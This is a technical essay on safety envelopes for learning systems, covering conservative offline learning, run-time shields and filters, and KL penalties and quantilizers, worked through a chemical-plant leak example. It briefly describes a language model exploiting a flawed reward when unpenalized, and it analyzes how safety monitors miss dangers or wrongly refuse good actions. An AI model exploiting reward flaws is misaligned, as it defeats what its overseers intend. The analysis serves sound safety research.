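With two actions, one of them well tried, this is 50 percent. With ten actions, five of them well tried, it is 99.6 percent, because there are 252 ways to choose five actions and only one consists of the five worst. In simulations of up to 10,000 random problems for each number of actions, the share in which pessimism actually did best quickly approached 100 percent as the number of actions grew.

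I would expect pessimism to do even better in ordinary operation, because operators do not choose at random and mostly repeat what works.

In emergencies where the usual responses fail, the well-tried actions are bad by definition, so these cases aren't a random sample either, and the 99.6 percent figure doesn't apply to them. Whether to try something new then depends on how many of the untried actions are good. If throttling has a value of 0.1, a good untried response 0.9 and any other untried response 0, picking an untried response at random has a higher expected value than throttling only if more than one in nine is good.

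Xiao and colleagues also prove that any rule that does well on one problem does arbitrarily worse on another than a rule suited to that problem. To compare the rules, they propose judging each loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value from the log. Pessimism is nearly optimal by this standard, while neutral and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily badly. But by this standard, a large loss is acceptable whenever the log has few trials of the best action. That is a reasonable way to grade a learner on the data it had, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer should accept the loss in an emergency.

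### The three rules in the plant

The table applies these rules to the plant's log, with α set to −2, 0 and 2 for illustration.

| Response | Trials | Pessimistic score | Neutral score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | 979 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Hold | 20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Flood | 1 | −1.4 | 0.60 | 2.6 |

The pessimistic and neutral rules both choose throttling, which is right for the old leaks and wrong for the new one. The optimistic rule chooses flooding, which is right for the new leak, but it would also choose flooding during every old leak, where throttling has the better record. It chooses flooding mostly because flooding is rare in the record. If the single rare entry had been for venting toxic gas, with an outcome of 0, venting would score 2.0 and the optimistic rule would choose it.

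Optimism makes more sense when a program can try again. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* studies programs that start from a log and then act repeatedly, and finds that an optimistic rule matches the best possible worst-case loss. The loss from a bad choice is limited to one round, and the program can use what it learns in later rounds, but an emergency may allow only one round.

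Given the true values for the new leak, the neutral rule selects flooding. Like BCQ and CQL, the pessimistic rule still selects throttling if it keeps the old counts, with scores of 0.04 for throttling, −0.25 for holding and −1.1 for flooding. Flooding would need six trials to score highest.

Buckman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of pessimistic method. The first penalizes an action according to how uncertain its value is. The second penalizes any departure from past behavior, which amounts to treating every departure as maximally uncertain. They place BCQ and CQL in the second group and show that such methods may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. They expected the first kind to replace the second, but in 2020 they knew of no sound way to compute the necessary uncertainty estimates for neural networks.

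Better uncertainty estimates would also have to cover familiar actions. Throttling scored between 0.74 and 0.86, far above its true value in the new leak. A pessimist who took seriously the chance of a new kind of leak would lower throttling's score as well as flooding's.

Even that might not be enough. Suppose engineers know that throttling is worth 0.1 and that flooding could be worth anything from 0 to 1. The pessimist compares the worst cases, 0.1 and 0, and throttles. Jiang and Xie point out that minimizing the worst-case *regret*, the shortfall from the best available action, can lead to a different choice. Throttling could fall short by 0.9 and flooding by only 0.1, so this rule favors flooding. (Flooding with probability 0.9 and throttling otherwise would reduce the worst-case expected regret slightly further, to 0.09.)

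Another option is to average over the possible values. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) argues that choosing by lower bounds is inherently flawed if the goal is low average regret under a prior, which is a probability distribution over the true values specified beforehand. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies a similar Bayesian principle, which falls between optimism and pessimism, to tasks with many steps. If every value of flooding from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the average would be 0.5, and a program that maximizes the average would flood.

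But an engineer who knew nothing about venting toxic gas would give it the same range and average as flooding, so both rules would treat the two actions alike. Dropping pessimism changes what a program does when it lacks knowledge, but the program still lacks the knowledge to tell a good untried action from a harmful one.

### Where the penalty falls

The structure of the penalty can encode some of that knowledge. Lin and colleagues, whose method avoids pessimism about the environment, infer that pessimism may harm generalization. They base this on evidence that learners generalize better when their data cover more states and actions. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that it matters more whether the penalty respects the symmetries of the task.

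The test task, Rotational Reacher, uses a simulated arm with two joints. Its shoulder sits somewhere on a circle, and its hand has to reach the center. Rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change which joint movements are best. The program trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and is tested at 100 others. A symmetric penalty lowers the value of an action equally at corresponding moments in all four positions.

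For very wide neural networks, Weltevrede and colleagues prove that a symmetric penalty can be arbitrarily large and still leave the policy optimal at new positions, with high probability. This requires the best action to have a large enough lead over the others in training. They also prove that in some tasks a far smaller asymmetric penalty guarantees failure.

Their proof of the second result uses a simpler task, in which one action ends the task with a reward and two others do nothing. Let the reward be 1, and let waiting one step reduce it to 0.9. Suppose there are four recorded positions. Neither idle action is penalized at the first, one has a penalty of 1 at the second, both do at the third, and only the other does at the fourth. Ending the task still has the highest value at all four. But the penalties follow a rotating pattern, which gives one idle action a value of about 1.11 halfway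 between the first two positions, more than the 1 for ending the task. A program that follows the pattern would do nothing there, and because doing nothing leaves it in the same state, it would do nothing forever. Penalties that only lower values in recorded states can therefore raise a value between those states.

The table shows the average return at new positions in Rotational Reacher, where 1 is about the best possible.

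| Largest penalty | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

More pessimism improved the results in the symmetric column because Weltevrede and colleagues subtracted the penalty from every action except the best one, which they took from a program they had already trained by trial and error. A larger penalty therefore gave the best action a larger lead. The plant's penalties have the opposite effect because they fall hardest on flooding, which is the right action. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the best action keeps the highest value in training, so it doesn't show that heavy pessimism about a correct response is harmless.

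A second experiment is closer to ordinary offline learning. The program used implicit Q-learning, another conservative method, to learn from records made at only one position. At new positions, it scored 0.49 after learning from expert records and 0.32 after learning from poor ones. Adding rotated copies of the data raised these scores to 0.94 and 0.61. Training the network to give the same output for an original and its rotated copy raised them to 0.98 and 0.85. With this training, the program did much better on poor records than it had on expert records when it made no use of the symmetry. Results with CQL were similar.

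The new positions in these tests come from the same distribution as the training positions, and the arm's physics stay the same throughout. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be limited to systems whose symmetries engineers know beforehand, and they tested it on only one task.

Within those limits, it could prevent some false rejections. Suppose a plant has two identical tanks and operators have flooded only the first. Engineers who know that the tanks are interchangeable could apply the first tank's record to the second, and the envelope would no longer reject flooding the second tank just because nobody had done it before. The new leak is harder because it breaks a symmetry that the log seems to support. The alarm is the same, but the values of the responses have changed. Training a network to treat all instances of that alarm alike would only make it more confident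 in throttling.

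## Run-time filters that treat the unfamiliar as unsafe

A run-time filter replaces the actions it blocks but, unlike conservative offline methods, doesn't change the learning program. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, call this *shielding*. A shield built from written rules treats new and familiar actions alike, while one learned from demonstrations usually blocks any action unlike those demonstrated.

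### A shield for a water tank

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a shield from a specification and a rough model of the environment. The specification lists what must never happen, in a formal language with terms such as "always" and "next". In their example, a learning program controls the inflow valve of a 100-liter hot-water tank. Water flows out at 0 to 1 liter per second and, while the valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 liters per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

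An algorithm treats this as a game against an environment that may do anything the model allows. It finds every position from which the controller can follow the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that lead to such positions. For example, it forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 liters. The shield can give the program a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or correct its choice afterward. *Follow the STARs* (2025) notes that shields treat the existing policy as a black box, so engineers can add one to a finished controller.

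Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could break a rule in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far. The shield can still block safe actions if the model is too conservative. For example, if the real inflow never exceeded 1.2 liters per second, opening the valve at 94 liters would be safe, but the shield would still block it.

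The shield can also become too permissive. It only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the game counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the controller. After that, no action can make the controller lose, so the shield allows every action. If the tank developed a hole and the water fell faster than the model allows, the shield would stop protecting the tank as soon as an observation contradicted the model.

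Engineers can also estimate the model from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates a shield built this way as new data arrive, and has to consider letting the agent try actions the shield currently blocks, which reduces safety somewhat. Without this exploration, the agent never collects the data that would correct the shield when it wrongly blocks an action.

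### Stopping where no demonstrator went

In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) use a record of the states a demonstrator visits instead of a specification. They end a training run as soon as the learner enters any other state. The learner receives no further reward for that run, so it learns to stay within the recorded states. Their main aim was faster learning, but the same trigger could serve as a safety envelope.

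A state's score is the share of demonstrations that visit it. The engineer sets an allowance ξ, and the algorithm removes the lowest-scoring states as long as their scores add up to no more than ξ.

Suppose the algorithm keeps every state the demonstrator has any chance of visiting. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the best policy under the emergency stop then earns at least as much as the demonstrator. The proof has three steps:

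1. Rewards are never negative, so ending a run early can only lower its total. Any policy therefore earns at least as much without the stop as with it.
2. The demonstrator never triggers the stop, so it earns the same either way.
3. The demonstrator's policy is one of those available under the stop, so the best of them earns at least as much.

If the algorithm also removes states that the demonstrator occasionally visits, and rewards are at most 1 per step, the loss relative to the demonstrator is at most ξ times the number of steps in a run. Another bound applies when scores are estimated from a limited number of demonstrations, but it is very loose. For an environment with 64 states, an extra error of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, it requires about 5.9 million demonstrations, although 10 were enough in one of the paper's tests.

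That test used a slippery grid on which a character often slides sideways. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the states made learning much faster and had only a minor effect on the final result, but removing too many eliminated states that the character needed to reach the goal. Another test, with a simulated running robot, used a simpler rule that ended a run when any measurement left the range seen in good runs. Many learners trained without this rule ended up flipping the robot over and scooting along, unusual behavior that in this case was worse than the running they learned with the rule.

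The theorem compares the learner with the demonstrator, not with the best possible policy. Ainsworth and colleagues write the gap to the best policy as a separate term, which depends entirely on which states the algorithm keeps. The two comparisons are the same only if the demonstrator was optimal. Like SPIBB's guarantee, the theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same.

Both limits matter in the plant. Suppose each response leads to its own state and the allowance is 0.01. The flooded state has a score of 0.001, so the algorithm removes it. For the old leaks, the theorem correctly bounds the resulting loss at 0.01 relative to the operators. For the new leak, the loss is 0.7 relative to holding, the best remaining response. Keeping every visited state would keep flooding available here, but only because someone happened to flood the system once.

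### Steering back toward familiar states

Ending a run is reasonable in a simulator, but a filter in a moving car has to supply another action. The in-distribution barrier functions of Castañeda and colleagues correct the proposed action. Castañeda and colleagues label a state "unsafe" if a model of the demonstrator assigns low probability to the action leading to it. A neural network then learns a score that is positive in recorded states and negative in the states labeled unsafe.

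The score may fall toward its threshold of zero only at a limited rate, which shrinks as the score gets closer. The filter chooses the action within this limit that is closest to the proposed one, so it starts correcting before the system reaches the edge of the familiar region. The edge's location depends partly on the cutoff for calling an action improbable. That cutoff is a probability density, so its value changes with the choice of units.

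Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on a robot crossing a room and a car in a corridor, both controlled from images. The car's controller only drove straight ahead. The comparison filter rejects any action whose density under the imitation model is too low, and its figures below are for the strictest of the three settings they report. The intervention figure is the sum of the squared changes to the proposed actions.

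| Task | Measure | No filter | Barrier function | Density filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | Time in violation | 46.7% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Room | Total intervention | 0 | 109 | 189 |
| Corridor | Time in violation | 81.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Corridor | Total intervention | 0 | 278 | 751 |

The barrier function was safer than the density filter and changed the proposed actions less. One likely reason is that the barrier function scores states, and an unusual action is often harmless if it leads to a familiar state. Castañeda and colleagues caution that they checked the barrier function's conditions only at the training points, so they can't guarantee that the system stays in familiar states.

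The experiment doesn't show how often the filter refuses good new actions. A car that drives straight into a wall needs correcting, and the total doesn't separate necessary corrections from unnecessary ones. The corridor also had no open door that the car could have driven through safely but the demonstrations never used.

### Counting uncertainty as failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter called UNISafe. The filter is built on a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after each action. The world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a *latent*, and makes its predictions in that form. In situations absent from its training data, it can predict things that would not happen. In one example, a simulated car enters an unfamiliar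 danger zone and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place.

UNISafe therefore trains several extra networks to predict the next latent, and scores each transition by how much they disagree:

*u* = entropy of their combined prediction − average entropy of their separate predictions.

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If every network makes the same vague prediction, the two terms are equal and *u* is zero, because the outcome is noisy. If each makes a precise but different prediction, *u* is high, because the networks lack data on what happens. UNISafe counts any transition with *u* above a threshold as a failure, along with the failures it learned from labeled data. It then computes which states lead to either kind of failure whatever the robot does, and switches to a fallback policy before the robot reaches those states.

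The computation treats a poorly predicted transition the same way as a collapsed tower. Seo and colleagues call these uncertain transitions "potentially unsafe", but the filter cannot represent the possibility that one is safe.

In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the outcomes from 1,000 starting positions.

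| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Learned from labeled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Learned from successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, also penalizing noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Counting uncertainty as failure cut failures by a third compared with the filter that used labels alone, but raised timeouts from 1 to 8 percent of runs. Penalizing both ignorance and noise stopped more than a quarter of the runs (last row), which shows why Seo and colleagues separate the two. Conservative Q-learning, adapted to the same task, failed in 33 percent of runs.

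They also tested the filter on a real robot playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 runs that had toppled the tower, the filter lowered the failure rate. Because all of these runs had originally failed, the test couldn't show whether the filter refuses actions unnecessarily.

### Conformal calibration and exchangeability

UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal calibration, a method that works with any score, good or bad. Suppose engineers have scored 99 ordinary runs held out of training, and that these runs and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. If the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 calibration scores, the new run exceeds it with a probability of at most 5 percent.

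The steps within a run depend on one another and aren't exchangeable, so Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole runs. They give each run a score that only a chosen fraction of its transitions exceed, then set the threshold from those scores. This guarantees that, with high probability, UNISafe flags no more than that fraction of the transitions in a new ordinary run.

The filter's accuracy depends heavily on its threshold. In a simulated driving task, the filter with the calibrated threshold recognized 93 percent of the safe states and 95 percent of the unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 changed these figures to 98 and 43 percent, and lowering it by 0.3 changed them to 85 and 96 percent. The task suited the method because the recorded cars had never entered the danger zone, so treating unfamiliar places as dangerous was mostly correct.

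A new emergency breaks exchangeability. If an engineer could pick the emergency run out of 100 shuffled runs, its rank would not be random. Its transitions could all fall above the threshold or all below it, and the guarantee doesn't limit either. Seo and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only data like the training data, and they assume that no unknown disturbances occur during operation.

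### Missed dangers and stalled robots

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe under changes absent from its training. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone that raised its speed by half. The networks had all learned from the same data, and their predictions of the car's next position still agreed, although all were wrong. The score stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

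In another simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal created a mismatch by changing the model's time step or feeding it delayed images. UNISafe, which had missed a danger that looked familiar, had the fewest failures in this test. But it often didn't finish the task because it repeatedly classified the scene as unfamiliar, handed control to the fallback and stalled.

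Their alternative measures how far the world model's last prediction was from what the cameras then showed. The filter draws a region around the next predicted state, wider when recent errors have been large, and evaluates the proposed action by the worst state in that region. This measures the model's current error rather than how unusual the situation is. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

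*Adaptive conformal inference* sets the region's width, widening it after each error that falls outside and tending to narrow it otherwise. Its guarantee doesn't require exchangeability. With Cao and Bansal's settings, the share of steps on which the error falls outside the region is within 17/*T* of 20 percent after *T* steps. The bound excludes no possible share for the first 21 steps (about two seconds in their simulation), and after 34 seconds the share could still be 25 percent.

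Cao and Bansal also cap the region's width so that the filter doesn't consider physically meaningless states. The cap comes from ordinary conformal calibration, so it still assumes exchangeability. They point out that the filter can break this assumption, because its recovery actions may not appear in the calibration runs.

In the plant, a filter of this kind would at least detect that throttling wasn't having its usual effect, and would then treat the model's predictions about throttling as unreliable. But it would have no more evidence for flooding than before, and its fallback would still come from the old model.

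### How well unfamiliarity predicts failure

Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe makes most sense if unusual runs fail more often. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that they do. They simulated robots following written instructions while the lighting, objects, camera position or wear on the robot changed without warning. One monitor they compared scored each run only by its distance from earlier successes. Across five sets of tests, a failed run looked more unusual than a successful run of the same task 63 to 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

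Unfamiliarity is therefore a useful warning sign. In one of the five sets, it beat every other monitor in the main comparison. But even at 81 percent, about one success in five looks more unusual than a randomly chosen failure. A filter strict enough to catch nearly all failures would also stop many successes.

Monitors trained on failures also do worse when the task or policy changes. On recordings of real robot arms, one such monitor ranked a failure above a success 62 percent of the time on its original task and 54 percent after the switch. Jadhav and colleagues note that recalibrating the threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of the scores. Updating the monitor after every run, using only whether the run had succeeded, raised the figure to 66 percent. This works for a robot that repeats a task dozens of times, but in a new kind of emergency the monitor has no earlier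 outcomes to learn from.

### Climbing back to the demonstrated action

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026), designed for robots that imitate people, uses both recorded failures and familiarity. It rates each moment by whether the target object is visible, whether it looks like the objects in the demonstrations and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A network learns how much to weight each rating at each stage of the task. The score Q(s,a) estimates the lowest combined rating that the run will reach after the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. A threshold of zero should separate runs that will succeed from runs that will fail.

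To learn where failures lie, they built a visual copy of the workspace and ran the policy in it about 500 times per task, with objects moved by up to 5 centimeters and turned by up to 30 degrees. About 40 percent of the runs failed. Training also shapes the score into a hill by discouraging values above

1 − α‖*a* − *a**‖,

where *a** is the action from a successful run in the same state and α sets the steepness. When the policy proposes an action with a negative score, the filter adjusts it in small steps uphill until the score is no longer negative, and halts if ten steps aren't enough.

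On two tasks, picking up a piece of candy and placing an object in a bowl, the policy succeeded in 20 to 25 percent of runs without the filter and in all runs with it. Ahmed and Begum ran 200 simulated trials and 50 real ones for each task and condition. The filter misclassified 1.58 percent of the safe cases in held-out data as unsafe.

That is a very low rate of false rejection, but it applies only to the kinds of disturbance the filter was trained on. Ahmed and Begum report that the score becomes unreliable beyond 5 centimeters or 30 degrees, and that the safe set can't adapt to new kinds of disturbance. The hill makes small corrections reliable because "uphill" leads toward something that worked before. But if the old action has become harmful in an emergency, as throttling has in the plant, the filter would steer a good proposal back toward it.

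### What a representation forces a filter to refuse

A filter may also refuse a safe action because it can't tell that action apart from a dangerous one. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) isolate this cause in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. If two situations have the same latent, any filter that relies on the latent must treat them alike, so if an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other, the filter misjudges it in one of them.

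Real latents hardly ever match exactly, so Mootz and colleagues sort similar latents and actions into cells. Suppose cell *j* holds *aⱼ* safe entries and *bⱼ* dangerous ones, and the filter makes a single decision for the whole cell. To accept no dangerous entry, it must refuse every cell in which *bⱼ* is at least 1, along with all the safe entries there. The share of safe entries it has to refuse is therefore at least

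sum of *aⱼ* over cells with *bⱼ* ≥ 1, divided by the sum of *aⱼ* over all cells.

They call this share the *overlap*. It is also achievable by refusing exactly those cells. If one cell held 90 safe entries and one dangerous entry, and another held 10 safe entries, the overlap would be 90 percent.

They measured it in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball toward a goal. A block sits in a random place and is visible only in the camera images. An action is dangerous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterward. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random pushes, in which about 17 percent of the actions were dangerous.

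Mootz and colleagues compared three filters that use safety labels in different ways. The first uses the planner's latent, which the world model learned without labels. The second uses a latent that the model learned from predictions and labels together. The third uses a separate encoder trained only on the labels. They calibrated each filter on dangerous actions, so the guarantee differs from UNISafe's. It limits the chance of accepting a dangerous action, but not how many safe ones the filter rejects.

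The next table shows the results. The fourth filter, included for reference, reads the simulator's exact state, including the block's position. The last column, from runs with the planner at the 2 percent limit, covers 109 episodes in which the block didn't cut off the goal.

| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused, 2% limit | Safe actions refused, 0.2% limit | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
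| Planner's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 67% | 39% |
| Latent trained with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 64% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 28% | 72% |
| Exact state | not measured | 26% | 60% | 74% |
| No filter | not applicable | 0% | 0% | 72% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of all 150 episodes that ended in a collision fell from 48 to 7 percent. The other two filters prevented slightly more collisions but left the ball short of its goal in more than 60 percent of the 109 episodes. (In the planner runs, the separate encoder used a different classifier, which refused 19 percent of safe actions in the recorded data.)

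Refusals rise steeply at the stricter limit because of how the engineers calibrated each threshold, using the danger scores of 598 dangerous actions. At a limit of 2 percent, the threshold is the 11th lowest score. At 0.2 percent, it is the lowest, so the filter refuses every action that looks at least as dangerous as the least dangerous-looking of the 598. At 20 percent, all four filters refused only 4 or 5 percent of safe actions.

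To check whether each latent included the block, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. The same push was dangerous in one scene of each pair and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent never distinguished the two scenes, refusing both pushes in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The filter with the separate encoder got both right in 86 percent of the pairs.

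The 2 percent limit is an average over all dangerous actions, so it did not reveal this weakness. The filter on the planner's latent accepted 1.8 percent of dangerous actions overall but 15 percent of those that were dangerous only because of the block.

Some refusals must come from the trained classifier and the strict limit rather than from a poor latent. The filter with the exact state had all the relevant information and still refused 26 percent of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder. Mootz and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the classifiers they trained, not the best possible ones. They also used only one maze and one world model.

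### Refusals caused by novelty

None of these refusals shows how the filters treat novelty. The test episodes used the same maze, the same kind of block and the same random pushes as the training and calibration episodes. The planner's pushes differed from the random ones, and Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend their guarantee to such pushes. But no new kind of object appeared, and no familiar action had a new effect.

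The two causes need different remedies. If the camera shows the block but the latent omits it, a better encoder can restore the distinction. If nobody has recorded what happens near a new kind of object, the filter has no outcomes to learn from, even if the encoder represents the object perfectly. Training an encoder only on past dangers might even make this worse, because that training doesn't reward keeping details that never mattered before.

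The plant has both problems, one after the other. The old leaks and the new one set off the same alarm, so they fall in the same cell. A sensor that distinguishes them would give the new leak its own cell, but that cell would have no entries and so would add nothing to the overlap, which counts only recorded entries. In that cell, a filter that refuses only cells containing a recorded danger would allow every action, including throttling, while a filter that treats the unfamiliar as unsafe would refuse every action, including flooding.

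Finer cells sharpen this conflict. When Mootz and colleagues doubled the number of latent cells from 100 to 200, the overlap for the separate encoder fell to 37 percent. If each cell were small enough to hold only a single entry, the overlap would be zero, but nearly every new situation would land in an empty cell.

Researchers could adapt the maze to measure refusals caused by novelty. After calibrating the filters, they could add a harmless new object, such as a painted patch on the floor, and a harmful one, such as a hole, and count how often each filter refuses to let the ball cross each object. Including the filter that uses the exact state, extended to cover the new objects, would help show whether errors come from information the latent omits or from the filter never having seen the object.

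## Penalties for departing from human behavior

A penalty lowers a system's reward for acting unlike people. Unlike a run-time filter, which either allows an action or replaces it, a penalty lets the system depart from human behavior if the expected reward is large enough to outweigh it. Developers of language models have made this kind of limit common. They first train a network, called the *base model*, to predict human writing. Then they use reinforcement learning to raise the reward for its answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is usually part of training rather than a separate envelope, though engineers can also enforce it as a fixed limit on how far the model may move.

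*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that without the KL penalty, the best policy produces only the text with the highest reward. If the reward is a flawed measure of what people want, that text may exploit the flaw.

### The price of a rare action

The usual charge is based on the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. If π₀(a) is the probability that people take action *a* and π(a) is the system's own probability, then

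KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log[π(a) / π₀(a)].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the system acts exactly as people do, and it grows as the system favors actions people rarely take. In the plant example, the divergence from the operators' behavior is 0.02 nats for always throttling and 6.9 nats for always flooding.

Training then maximizes

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖π₀),

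where *r* is the reward and β is the penalty weight. The best policy is

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for *r*(*a*) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so J is highest when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with human behavior as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

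In the plant's log, the operators throttle with probability 0.979, hold with 0.020 and flood with 0.001. If someone works out the true values in the new leak (0.1, 0.2 and 0.9), the formula gives these policies:

| Penalty weight β | Throttle | Hold | Flood | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 91.8% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 24.4% | 1.4% | 74.3% | 0.70 |
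| 0.05 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.90 |

Halving the weight β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the probability of flooding from 5 to 74 percent. A rare action becomes more probable than a common one when its advantage in reward exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio of their human probabilities. Flooding has an advantage of 0.8 over throttling, and the ratio is 979, whose logarithm is 6.9, so flooding is more probable at any weight below about 0.116. If the operators flooded only one time in a million, the threshold would be 0.058. A thousandfold drop in human probability therefore only halves the threshold, whereas BCQ's cutoff would have excluded flooding regardless of its reward.

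An engineer has to choose the weight before the emergency, but tests on old leaks would hardly show the difference between 0.1 and 0.2. With the log's averages for those leaks, the system throttles more than 99 percent of the time at either weight, whereas in the new leak the plant's survival depends on the choice.

### Actions with no probability at all

If humans have zero probability of taking an action, its probability stays at zero whatever its reward, as with the offline method PSPO. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about language models. If engineers estimated the human probabilities by counting actions in a log that contained no flooding, the penalty would act as an absolute ban, like the hard limits in some offline methods.

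A neural network rarely assigns anything a probability of exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the last step of a language model's calculation gives every *token* (a word or part of one) some positive probability, and hence every text the rules permit. But many correct answers are so improbable that they would never appear in practice. Developers can also reintroduce exact zeros by using common sampling methods that drop the least likely tokens, which also keeps extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open Chinese model, describes applying the same exclusions to the version of the model being trained. Otherwise, that version would choose from a different set of tokens than the earlier version that wrote the text, which destabilizes training.

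### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor described another compromise in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks actions by expected reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a share *q* of the probability of human behavior, and picks one of them at random, weighted by how likely people are to choose it.

With *q* = 0.1 in the plant, and again using the true values, the best tenth of the operators' behavior contains all of the flooding (0.001), all of the holding (0.020) and enough throttling to fill the rest (0.079). The quantilizer therefore floods 1 percent of the time, holds 20 percent and throttles 79 percent. With *q* = 0.01, it floods 10 percent of the time and holds the other 90 percent.

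This approach is attractive because it limits expected harm. No action can be more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under human behavior, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what human behavior would cause in the same situation. The limit applies to every kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought to measure.

A KL limit gives much weaker protection against any single action than keeping only the best fraction of human behavior does. Keeping the best 37 percent produces a divergence of about 1 nat and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most 2.7 in a million. A policy with the same divergence can take that action about 9.5 percent of the time if it departs from human behavior only by making that action more likely.

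A quantilizer's limit on rare actions applies even when the rare action is right. It floods with a probability of at most 0.001/*q*, however strong the evidence for flooding is. To flood half the time, it needs a *q* of 0.002, and the guarantee then allows 500 times the harm of human behavior. Like SPIBB's guarantee, this one is relative to past behavior, so it doesn't ensure safety in the new leak at any *q*. A quantilizer also can never take an action that people never take.

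### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo included a model of human play, trained on records of games between strong players. According to that model, the chance of a person choosing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was about 1 in 10,000. Some commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and professionals came to admire the move.

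A filter that blocked every move people play less than once in 1,000 times would have blocked move 37. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would have played it at most 1 percent of the time. For a KL penalty, suppose that a conventional move had a human probability of 0.3 and that move 37 raised the chance of winning by 2 percentage points over that move (both figures are invented). People would then be about 3,000 times as likely to play the conventional move. The natural logarithm of 3,000 is about 8, so AlphaGo would have chosen move 37 only if the penalty weight was below 0.02/8, or 0.0025.

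AlphaGo was able to play the move because it used human behavior to guide its search without limiting its choice. It first explored the moves that people favored. As it explored a move more deeply, it gave less weight to the probability that a human would play that move and more to the results of the exploration.

Go suits this approach unusually well because its rules are fully known, so a program can look ahead reliably, and the worst outcome is a lost game. A controller facing a new leak has no comparable simulator. Excluding moves below a cutoff of 1 in 1,000 would also have been correct in nearly every other case, since most moves that strong players never make are bad.

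### When the imitator has seen nothing like it

These calculations all assume that the human probabilities are known. In practice, engineers have an *imitator*, a model fitted to records of what people did, and the penalty measures distance from the imitator. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this difference can matter.

Suppose the plant's operators would never vent toxic gas, but the imitator gives venting a probability of 1 percent. The imitator is good by the usual standard, because the operators' divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. A system that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, even though it vents gas once in a hundred cases and its divergence from the operators themselves is infinite.

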